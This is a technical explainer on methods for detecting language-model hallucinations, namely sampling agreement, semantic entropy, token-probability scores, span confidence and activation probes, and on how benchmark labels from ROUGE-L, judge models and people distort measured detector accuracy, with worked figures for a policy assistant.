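A language model chooses each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this variation to detect hallucinations. It samples further answers to the same question and checks whether they support or contradict the original. The idea is that a fact the model has learned should stay the same across answers, whereas an invented one should vary.

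Suppose the assistant's original answer is 23%. Of nine further samples, five give 23%, three give 21% and one gives 20%. The exact match rate is the share of further samples that are identical to the original, here 5/9 or 0.56, so h is 0.44. However, exact matching treats "23%" and "The rate is 23 per cent" as different answers. An entailment model avoids this problem:

confidence = (1/m) × Σ (1 − pⱼ)

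Here m is the number of further samples, and pⱼ is the probability that sample j contradicts the original, averaged over the two orders in which the pair can be given to the entailment model. If pⱼ is 0.02 for the five matching samples and 0.95 for the other four, the confidence is 0.57 and h is 0.43.

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and the builder has to set it above zero. At zero the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so agreement between answers is not evidence that they are correct. A threshold chosen at one temperature may not suit another.

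### Semantic entropy

The best-known agreement score is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Nature, 2024). It is meant to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when they repeatedly asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, with identical instructions, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D.

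The method first samples answers to the question at a temperature of 1, with ten samples in the main experiments. It then groups them by meaning, so that two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. The program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. With ten samples, this takes 18 entailment checks if all the answers agree and up to 90 if they all differ.

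The last step is to compute the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

In the simplest version, pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. Another version weights each sample by its token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counts worked about as well, and counting requires only the text of the samples.

The ten answers about Portuguese tax fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, so the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

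SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Bouchard and Chauhan divide by this maximum to get a score, h, between 0 and 1. Here, h is 0.39.

Without the grouping step, a model that consistently names Paris as the capital of France would look uncertain if its wording varied between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". But the grouping can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The program put them in different groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

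Semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the question and doesn't depend on which answer the user receives. If the assistant showed the single answer of 20%, the entropy would still be 0.90, but the exact match rate would be zero. A builder who uses semantic entropy should therefore show an answer from the largest group.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy without grouping. P(True) improved with model size, so it may compare better on today's models.

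Longer answers take more steps to score, because two samples may differ only in which facts they cover. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the program averaged the entropy across each claim's questions. With two questions per claim, an answer with five claims would need 30 new replies.

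Later results are mixed. The original tests withheld the passages supplied with some questions, because the models made too few mistakes when they could read them. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) included the passages. With Qwen2.5-7B, semantic entropy scored about 0.80 on two sets of questions without passages and 0.60 on two sets with them. Llama-2-7B showed no such drop. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy were close to guessing on RAGTruth, a set of document-based answers that people have checked for hallucinations. The 2024 figure may therefore not hold for assistants that retrieve documents.

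Sampling is also slow. Qiao and colleagues timed Qwen2.5-7B on 100 questions. Generating one answer per question took 11.2 seconds in total, while generating seven per question and checking them for entailment took about 39 seconds, excluding the time to load the entailment model.

#### Ten identical wrong answers

Now suppose all ten samples give Portugal's tax rate as 21%, which was the rate until the end of 2010. There is one group with a share of 1, and ln 1 is 0, so the semantic entropy is 0. Ten correct answers would get the same score. The exact match rate and the non-contradiction score also show no risk for the wrong answer, and more samples would not help if the model always gives the same answer.

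Farquhar and colleagues' method is not meant to detect mistakes that a model has learned from bad training data, which they regard as a different problem from confabulation, with a different cause.

A score of 0 doesn't even show that the model always gives the same answer. If it gives a different answer 10% of the time, all ten samples will still agree about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power).

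### Token probabilities

Some providers return the probability of each token the model chose. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product falls with length, as it does for claim scores. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities p₁ to p_T, where T is the number of tokens:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

Perplexity, a common measure of a model's uncertainty, is 1 divided by this number.

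An average can hide a short error in a long answer. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, of which 19 have a probability of 0.98 and one, a wrong figure, has a probability of 0.20. The geometric mean is 0.91, so h is only 0.09. Using the lowest token probability instead gives an h of 0.80. But the lowest probability may belong to a rare but correct name, or to a word that the model splits into unusual pieces. It can also be low because the model had several good ways to phrase the same thing.

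Scores based on token probabilities need no extra model calls, so they take far less computation than the other options when a provider supplies the probabilities. They miss errors that the model writes with high probability.

### Lowest Span Confidence

Qiao and colleagues designed Lowest Span Confidence (LSC) as a compromise between averaging the whole answer and relying on one token. It finds the pair of neighbouring words in which the model was least confident. First it averages the token probabilities within each word k to get a word confidence, qₖ. It then averages each word with the next and keeps the lowest result:

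R = −ln [ min over k of (qₖ + qₖ₊₁)/2 ]

R is 0 if the model gave every word a probability of 1, and it has no upper limit. The method needs one answer and no training.

One model's answer contained the claim that "France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", but according to its source, India had opposed American involvement. LSC picked out "opposed Indian", with an R of 5.89, meaning the model's average confidence in the two words was about 0.3%. This score placed the answer at the 99.9th percentile of risk among comparable answers, while perplexity placed it at the 39.5th.

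The researchers tested LSC mainly on Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The table gives AUROC.

| Test | Models | LSC | Lowest token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, TriviaQA, SQuAD and CoQA (2,000 questions each) | All four | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| HotpotQA, questions that need several facts (2,000) | Llama-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 | 0.66–0.80 | 0.61–0.77 | 0.57–0.74 |
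| RAGTruth (899 answers) | Llama-2, 7B and 13B | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| FELM, open-ended answers (847) | Llama-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

On short answers, LSC often matched methods that sample six more responses. With Llama-2-7B, LSC and semantic entropy both scored 0.75 on Natural Questions, while on SQuAD LSC scored 0.84 and semantic entropy 0.75. LSC was also more accurate when the researchers chose a threshold on one set of short questions and applied it to another. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers) was 69%, against 64% for semantic entropy.

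On longer answers, LSC was only a little better than guessing. The best span length depends on the type of answer. On the four sets of short questions, the least confident single word did about as well as the pair (0.81), and the least confident whole sentence did worse (0.69). On RAGTruth, the single word scored 0.37, the pair 0.59 and the sentence 0.67.

LSC is likely to miss a single wrong number in a long answer, even when the model was unsure of it, which is a particular problem for a policy assistant. Suppose the model writes "ten days" with almost no confidence in "ten" but near certainty about the words on either side. Averaging "ten" with either neighbor gives about 0.5, so R can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, which is low for a long answer. In RAGTruth, an answer with invented instructions for baking hard-boiled eggs also scored 0.69 and ranked among the safest 1% of comparable answers.

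LSC also rarely catches confident errors. Qiao and colleagues set a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the sound answers in RAGTruth. At that threshold, LSC caught 15% of ordinary hallucinations but only 9% of those the model had written with high overall confidence. Flagging 10% of answers at random would have caught 10% of each.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. A hidden state is the list of several thousand numbers that represents a token at a given layer. If hallucinated answers tend to produce different numbers from sound ones, the probe can learn the difference. SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, is an early example that researchers still use for comparison.

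To train a probe, the builder has the model answer a set of questions and labels each answer as sound or hallucinated. The builder then runs each question and answer through the model and saves the hidden state from one layer, taken either at the last token or as an average over the answer. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that best separate the two groups:

h = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

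Here x is the hidden state, w contains one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. The builder repeats this for several layers, keeps the best and tests it on questions not used in training. Later layers usually work better. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.74 at 20% of a model's depth and 0.90 at 85%.

Running a probe adds little computation because the model has already produced the activations. In tests, SAPLMA took about a tenth of a second per answer. The main drawbacks are that a probe needs labelled examples and a model whose activations can be inspected.

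Some published results for probes are too good to accept without question. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 on questions from HaluEval, the benchmark on which HALT-RAG also did suspiciously well. Hussain and Kantarcioglu got 0.98 on HaluEval by comparing the wording of the answers, without using a language model's activations. In the 2026 paper, a measure taken at the model's first block, before most of its processing, already scored 0.87 to 0.94, so the probe may have learned the style of the false answers rather than anything about truth.

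Probes still did better than the alternatives on HaluBench, a benchmark that Hussain and Kantarcioglu consider free of this flaw. They compared 22 methods, and only SAPLMA and their own probe, both trained on labelled examples, were reliably better than guessing, at about 0.91.

#### New subjects and tasks

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, which may have nothing to do with hallucination. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a clear case in RAGTruth, whose answers come from three tasks: answering questions, summarizing, and turning structured data into prose. For Llama-2-7B, people had marked 86% of the data-to-prose answers as hallucinated, against 52% of the question answers and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flagged every data-to-prose answer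 and passed everything else had an AUROC of 0.71, while the SAPLMA probe had 0.70. A probe could also identify the data-to-prose task perfectly from the activations, so a hallucination probe could get a similar score by recognizing the task.

The same researchers trained a simple probe on RAGTruth, where it scored 0.80 overall but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. On SQuAD, a different set of questions, it scored 0.51.

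Probes transfer better between similar sets of questions. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, trained probes on school science questions and tested them on trivia, and vice versa. On errors that varied from sample to sample, the probes scored 0.86 to 0.92, not far below the scores of probes trained and tested on the same set. *HACK* (2025) reports a difference of less than 5% when only the style of the prompt changed. A probe for short factual questions may therefore work on other short factual questions, but a company shouldn't expect it to work on summaries of contracts without new labelled examples.

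#### New models

A probe's weights apply to particular positions in one model's hidden states, and there is no reason to expect the same positions in another model to represent the same things. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes each of its probes as tied to one model, one layer and one numerical precision. A company that upgrades its model therefore has to collect new activations and retrain the probe. It can reuse the labels if the new model only reads the old answers and doesn't generate new ones. Collecting the activations took under an hour per model on one A100 processor.

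A probe can use activations from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. A company with a closed model can pass the finished answer through an open model and probe the open model's activations. In *Grounding Probes*, this gave an average AUROC of 0.86 across the tasks in RAGTruth. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) also reports that probes worked on other models' text. Probes on larger models did better, and text from larger models was harder to check, probably because some of its correct statements rely on facts that a small model hasn't learned.

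The RAGTruth result seems to contradict Hussain and Kantarcioglu, who found that no method, including probes, did significantly better than guessing on the same benchmark. They may have used too little data, since they had only 500 RAGTruth examples, 400 of them for training, and their own probe had 49,164 inputs on the largest models.

### Confident repeated errors

Tan and colleagues measured how badly each family does on errors that a model repeats. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. They tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the science and trivia questions. The table gives the range of AUROC across models and question sets.

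| Method | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Among methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that vary and the worst at detecting repeated errors. It gives a repeated error a score at or near 0, the minimum, so a correct answer can score little or no lower. Any correct answer that the model phrases inconsistently scores higher than the error, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5.

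Repeated errors may make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that vary between samples, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. The test only covered models of up to 72 billion parameters, and its sampling temperature of 0.5 made repetition more likely than a temperature of 1 would have. Still, if the pattern continues, semantic entropy would be least useful on the strongest models.

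A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated an error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through a second model, trained a probe on its activations, and took a weighted average of that probe's score and the score from a probe on the model that wrote the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, the model's own probe scored 0.83 on repeated errors, and a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.87. Combining the two raised the score only to 0.88, so most of the gain came from having a larger and different model read the answer.

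For the Portuguese tax question, looking up the rate is better than asking a second model, which might well have learned the old figure from the same web pages.

### Neighbourhood consistency

A model that gives the same correct answer every time may still change it when the prompt is misleading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading material to the prompt, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when the prompt showed other agents agreeing on Palis.

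The researchers suspected that a model holds a fact more firmly if it also knows related facts. For each of 2,000 questions they prepared about eight neighbouring questions on prerequisites, implications and associated topics. Their score, neighbour-consistency belief (NCB), is:

NCB = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p* is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m neighbouring questions. Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly, and its shares for four neighbouring questions are 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Its NCB is 0.57, although agreement on the main question alone would suggest complete confidence.

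Xu and colleagues tested four models with roughly 30 billion parameters, only on questions that each model had answered correctly every time. They compared the 35% of questions with the highest NCB against the 35% with the lowest. When the prompt included misleading remarks from other agents, accuracy fell by the following amounts, in percent.

| Model | High NCB | Low NCB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
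| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

NCB predicts which correct answers are fragile, but many high-scoring answers also failed. Asking the model to reconsider its answer usually reduced the damage, while asking it to reason step by step before answering sometimes increased it.

NCB can't score live answers as it stands, because computing it requires the correct answers to the main question and all its neighbours. It also takes about 110 samples per fact, 30 for the main question and 10 for each neighbour. The experiments included only facts that the models knew, so they don't show whether a confident, repeated error would get a low score. A detector could instead check whether the model's answers to related questions contradict one another. This would not require the correct answers, but Xu and colleagues did not test it.

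Their results do matter for an assistant that retrieves documents. A model may give the same answer ten times out of ten when the prompt contains only the question, then change its answer when an irrelevant or mistaken passage is added. A builder who uses sampling should therefore draw the samples from a prompt that includes the passages the model had when it wrote the answer. Even then, a misleading passage may cause the same mistake in all ten samples.

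## Deciding which test answers count as hallucinations

Researchers test a detector by comparing its scores with labels that mark each test answer as hallucinated or sound. The labels come from people, a text-overlap measure or a judge model, and all three make mistakes. A detector can therefore get a high AUROC by predicting mistakes in the labels rather than actual hallucinations.

Researchers usually start with a set of questions that have short reference answers, such as the trivia set TriviaQA. A language model answers the questions, and a program labels each answer by comparing it with the reference. The detector scores the same answers without access to the references, and the researchers calculate its AUROC from the scores and the labels.

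### Labelling by text overlap

Many papers compare the answer with the reference using ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and calculates what share of each text the series makes up. The score is the harmonic mean of the two shares. An answer that scores above a threshold counts as not hallucinated, but the threshold varies between papers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists some that use 0.3 and others that use 0.5.

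*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of both correct and wrong answers being misclassified. One question asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". A model gave a correct twelve-word answer ending in 1813, but only one word matches the reference, so the score is 0.15. Another asks how many episodes a television season had. The model answered "23 episodes" and the reference is "24 episodes", so half of each text matches and the score is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the correct answer counts as a hallucination and the wrong one doesn't.

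When the reference is a single word and an answer of n words contains it once, the score is 2/(n + 1). Even an accurate answer therefore scores below 0.3 if it has six or more words.

### Two criteria for the same label

A correct answer often contains true information that a short reference lacks. Valjakka and colleagues argue that automatic labellers tend to penalize such answers. The labellers measure faithfulness to the reference, but the benchmark is meant to measure factual correctness.

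The researchers define both criteria formally. For an answer a and a set of reference answers R:

y_faith = 1 if a contains any claim c such that R ⊭ c

y_fact = 1 if a contains any claim c such that R ⊨ ¬c, or such that c is specific, checkable and false

A value of 1 means hallucinated, and 0 means not hallucinated. R ⊭ c means the reference does not entail the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means it contradicts the claim. The criteria differ when the reference neither entails nor contradicts the claim. Suppose the question asks for Portugal's standard rate of value added tax and the reference is "23%".

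| Answer | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0 | 0 |
| 23%, up from 21% in 2010 | 1 | 0 |
| 23%, up from 15% in 2010 | 1 | 1 |
| 21% | 1 | 1 |
| I'm not sure | 0 | 0 |

The two criteria give different results only for the second answer, which adds a true detail. The third answer is hallucinated under both because it includes a false detail, even though its main answer is right.

### The Helsinki labelling study

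To measure how much this matters, Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, giving 900 answers. One person checked each answer for factual correctness against the reference answer, then looked up anything that was still unclear. They labelled 401 answers as hallucinated and 499 as sound.

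A second person independently labelled 300 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 271, or 90%. Raw agreement can be misleading, however, because two people who labelled at random would also agree on many answers. The study therefore uses Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the labellers agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the two people, it was 0.81.

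The table below shows how kappa works for one judge model, GPT-5.4, on Mistral's 300 answers. The researchers gave the judge two prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and it barred the judge from using outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, correct details missing from the reference did not count as hallucinations.

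| Human label | Faithfulness prompt: hallucinated | Faithfulness prompt: sound | Factual prompt: hallucinated | Factual prompt: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated (153) | 153 | 0 | 136 | 17 |
| Sound (147) | 144 | 3 | 40 | 107 |

With the faithfulness prompt, the judge agreed with the person on 156 of 300 answers, or 52%. The judge called 99% of the answers hallucinated and the person called 51% hallucinated, so chance agreement was 0.99 × 0.51 + 0.01 × 0.49, or about 51%, and kappa was only 0.02. With the factual-correctness prompt, agreement rose to 81% and chance agreement was 50%, for a kappa of 0.62.

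GPT-5.4 followed the faithfulness prompt almost literally, but the human labels measured something else, so the low figure doesn't show that the model is a poor judge.

#### How the label sources compared

The study also tested ROUGE-L, BERTScore (which measures embedding similarity), an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, and six other judge models. The kappa ranges below cover the three models that wrote the answers, and the error counts are totals for all 900 answers.

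| Label source | Kappa | Sound answers labelled hallucinated (of 499) | Hallucinated answers labelled sound (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.35–0.47 | 63 | 195 |
| BERTScore | 0.32–0.49 | 146 | 123 |
| Strict entailment | 0.03–0.05 | 468 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 0.02–0.31 | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 0.62–0.78 | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 0.69–0.74 | 84 | 43 |
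| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 0.71–0.76 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B, faithfulness prompt | 0.23–0.37 | 216 | 108 |
| Llama-3-8B, factual prompt | 0.22–0.47 | 26 | 260 |

The entailment model flagged nearly every correct answer as a hallucination. A reference answer of one or two words entails very little, so almost any full sentence fails the test.

ROUGE-L mostly made the opposite mistake, accepting wrong answers. It tends to reject long correct answers at a threshold of 0.3, but the researchers had tuned the threshold to match the human labels as closely as possible, and the best values were between 0.03 and 0.10. At such a low threshold, a wrong answer can pass because it shares a word or two with the reference. Tuning therefore replaced one kind of error with the other, and ROUGE-L's kappa stayed well below that of the best judges.

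Claude Opus 4.7 did nearly as well with either prompt, while GPT-5.4's results changed completely. Both were leading models, so a builder can't predict from a judge's general ability how it will interpret an ambiguous instruction. Llama-3-8B became too lenient with the factual prompt and missed 260 hallucinations. It had applied the same rule correctly to six simple cases beforehand, so a few easy examples are not enough to validate a judge.

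The factual prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have explained the improvement. To test this, the researchers wrote a short factual prompt and a long faithfulness prompt, and ran all four versions with GPT-5 mini. Most of the improvement came from the definition of a hallucination. Kappa was 0.71 for the short factual prompt and 0.74 for the long one, compared with 0.41 and 0.31 for the short and long faithfulness prompts.

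#### Removing the elaborations

If judges with the faithfulness prompt object to true additions, removing the additions should eliminate many of the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on 140 answers that both people had labelled sound. They had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each answer down to its core only by deleting words. For example, one answer correctly named Melbourne as the city the River Yarra flows through, but added that it is the capital of Victoria. People then checked the shortened answers and rejected two, leaving 138. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

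With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5 mini flagged 73 of the 138 original answers but only 32 of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, and four went from passed to flagged. Elaboration therefore caused more than half of the original false alarms, but something else must have caused the 28 that remained.

#### Limits of the study

The questions were in English, the references were short, and three small models wrote the answers. The main results also rely on one person's labels, with no discussion to settle disagreements, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be that person's mistakes.

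Answer length is a more serious concern for anyone applying the results to a real assistant. A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, and the judges agreed less often with the human labels on those. But long answers were harder to judge even when complete. The three best judges disagreed with the main human labeller on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Many answers from a policy assistant would be in the longer group.

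Faithfulness is the right target for the policy assistant, but the study did not collect human labels for it. A judge with a faithfulness prompt may work well for the assistant if it receives the whole policy passage instead of a two-word reference, but these results can't confirm that.

### What happens to detector scores when the labels change

*The Illusion of Progress* measures how much the choice of labels affects the measured accuracy of published detectors. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered three sets of questions, and the researchers labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. They calculated each detector's AUROC against both sets of labels. As a baseline, they used answer length as a hallucination score, treating longer answers as more likely to be hallucinations.

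The averages for Mistral's answers are below. EigenScore, one of the detectors, measures how much a model's internal activations vary between samples.

| Score | AUROC, ROUGE-L labels | AUROC, judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| EigenScore | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.74 | 0.57 |

With ROUGE-L labels, an answer's word count predicted whether it was labeled a hallucination better than any detector in the study. Mistral had often written long answers despite an instruction to be brief, and ROUGE-L marked most of them wrong. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while the judge marked 39.0% correct. A detector could therefore score well by recognizing long answers, and EigenScore had a correlation of 0.89 with answer length.

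In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information. After four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open had risen from 0.85 to 0.96.

The largest fall for any detector was on NQ-Open, where perplexity's score dropped 31%, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports the fall as 45.9% because it divides the loss by the lower score. Changing the labels affected results for Llama much less. Semantic entropy's average score on Llama's answers was 0.75 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.76 with judge labels.

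Length remained a fairly good predictor of hallucinations even with judge labels. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, the average length of Mistral's ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy. Longer answers contain more errors, so length is a legitimate signal as well as a source of bias. A builder should include length as a baseline in every test, because a detector that can't beat it is probably not worth using.

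The paper's evidence for preferring the judge is weaker than it looks. Human labellers agreed with the judge much more than with ROUGE-L on 200 answers, but the researchers had chosen those answers because the two methods conflicted on them, so the figures don't show how accurate either method is on ordinary answers.

#### Random and systematic label errors

A test can rank detectors correctly even if some of its labels are wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows mathematically that label errors unrelated to a detector's scores pull its AUROC towards 0.5 but, on average, leave the order of detectors unchanged. For example, if half the test answers are hallucinated and 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the measured AUROC is 0.8 times the true one, plus 0.1. True values of 0.85 and 0.75 would be measured as 0.78 and 0.70.

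The ranking of detection methods can change when the same factor, such as answer length, affects both the label errors and a detector's scores. A researcher could exploit this by choosing the labelling rule that favours a preferred method. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) tried this deliberately and raised the share of tests in which answer length ranked among the top three methods from 25% to 31%.

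Judge labels can create a similar bias if the detector is also a judge. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on answers that models had written from retrieved documents. One detector, a judge model with a few worked examples in its prompt, had an F1 of 0.93 against labels from a judge model but only 0.69 against human labels. The judge's labels were right only 75% of the time, and the detector mostly repeated the judge's mistakes. Newer comparisons often use judge labels, as OpenHalDet does, so it helps to check whether the leading detectors resemble the labeller.

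### Labelling a test set

Before labeling the policy assistant's 1,000 answers, the company should write down what counts as a hallucination, with examples of borderline cases. For this assistant, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the policies in force don't support. The remark that Portugal uses the euro would count, even though it is true, but the outdated mileage rate would not if the old document were still officially in force.

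The company also has to decide how to treat partly wrong answers. Chen and colleagues had people label each sentence, then gave the whole answer the label of its worst sentence. For *HalluScore*, a set of Arabic questions, Alansari and Luqman (2026) separately recorded answers that answered the main question correctly but added invented facts. The company could also record these answers separately and still count them as hallucinated when it calculates recall.

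Next, two people should label the same sample independently. Chen and colleagues found that a single trained annotator was right about 77% of the time on their long documents, but when two annotators agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. In the first round, the researchers added two more annotators whenever the first two disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. A low kappa (agreement corrected for chance) often means that the written criterion is unclear, in which case the company should revise it and label a new sample.

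The sample has to be fairly large. If the company picks 300 answers at random, only about 30 will be hallucinated. In the Helsinki study, where almost half the answers were hallucinated, a sample of 300 still left a 95% confidence interval for kappa of 0.73 to 0.88.

If labelling every answer by hand is too expensive, people can label a sample and a judge model can label the rest, once the company has compared the judge's labels with the human ones. The judge needs the full policy passages and the same written criterion as the human labellers, and it should preferably be a different model from the one the detector uses. The comparison should report kappa as well as raw agreement. If 10% of the answers are hallucinations, a judge that calls every answer sound will agree with a perfect human labeller 90% of the time, but its kappa will be 0.

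#### Counting errors by direction

The company should also count separately how often the judge passes incorrect answers and how often it rejects correct ones. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's judgments with human labels on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA and found 95.3% agreement. GPT-5 mini passed only 4 of the 873 answers that people had marked incorrect, but rejected 83 (8.5%) of the 980 that they had marked correct.

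At the policy assistant's base rate, those errors would matter much more than one would expect from the 95.3% figure. If the judge rejected 8.5% of the 900 sound answers, it would wrongly label about 76 of them as hallucinated. It would also correctly label nearly all of the 100 real hallucinations, so around 43% of the answers it called hallucinated would be sound. A good detector tested against these labels would then appear to miss many hallucinations when it had correctly accepted sound answers.

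This judge's errors are easy to correct because it almost never passes a bad answer. A person could review only the 176 or so answers it rejects. With a judge that is too lenient, like Llama-3-8B in the Helsinki study, someone would have to search for missed hallucinations among the much larger number of answers it passes.

#### Abstentions

Finally, the company must decide how to label an answer such as "I can't find this in the policies". *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations. Valjakka and colleagues count them as sound unless they contain a false claim. *CHORD* (2026) has its judge label abstentions separately, then groups them with the correct answers.

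Counting refusals as hallucinations can considerably change a detector's measured recall. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a test in which Llama refused to answer 924 of 4,150 questions, or 22%. Suppose 40 of the policy assistant's 900 sound answers are refusals, and the detector passes all of them because they contain no claims to check. If the company counts refusals as hallucinations, the hallucination count rises from 100 to 140 and the detector's measured recall falls from 80% to 57%, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

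A refusal may be unhelpful, but it doesn't present false information as true. The company should therefore give refusals their own label, exclude them when it tests the detector, and report how often they occur. The refusal rate will show whether the assistant is avoiding hallucinations by refusing questions it could have answered.

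## Measuring how well a detector separates good answers from bad

Once a company has labelled its test answers, it can count how often the detector was right. The policy assistant's detector flags 80% of hallucinated answers (its recall), and 47% of the answers it flags are hallucinated (its precision). Of the answers it passes, 2.4% are hallucinated. The last two figures would change if hallucinations became rarer or more common, even if the detector worked as before.

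### How the base rate changes precision

Suppose the detector always catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers at three base rates.

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers flagged | 16 of 20 | 80 of 100 | 240 of 300 |
| Sound answers flagged | 98 of 980 | 90 of 900 | 70 of 700 |
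| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 14% | 47% | 77% |
| Hallucinated share of passed answers | 0.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| F1 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Precision is easiest to work out with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall / false-alarm rate)

Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it flags. With a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a flag multiplies the odds of a hallucination by 0.80/0.10, or 8. If 10% of all answers are hallucinations, a flagged answer has a 47% probability of being one (the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9). If the base rate is 2%, the probability is only 14% (the odds rise from 1 to 49 to 8 to 49). To reach a precision of 50% at the 2% base rate with the same recall, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about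 1.6%.

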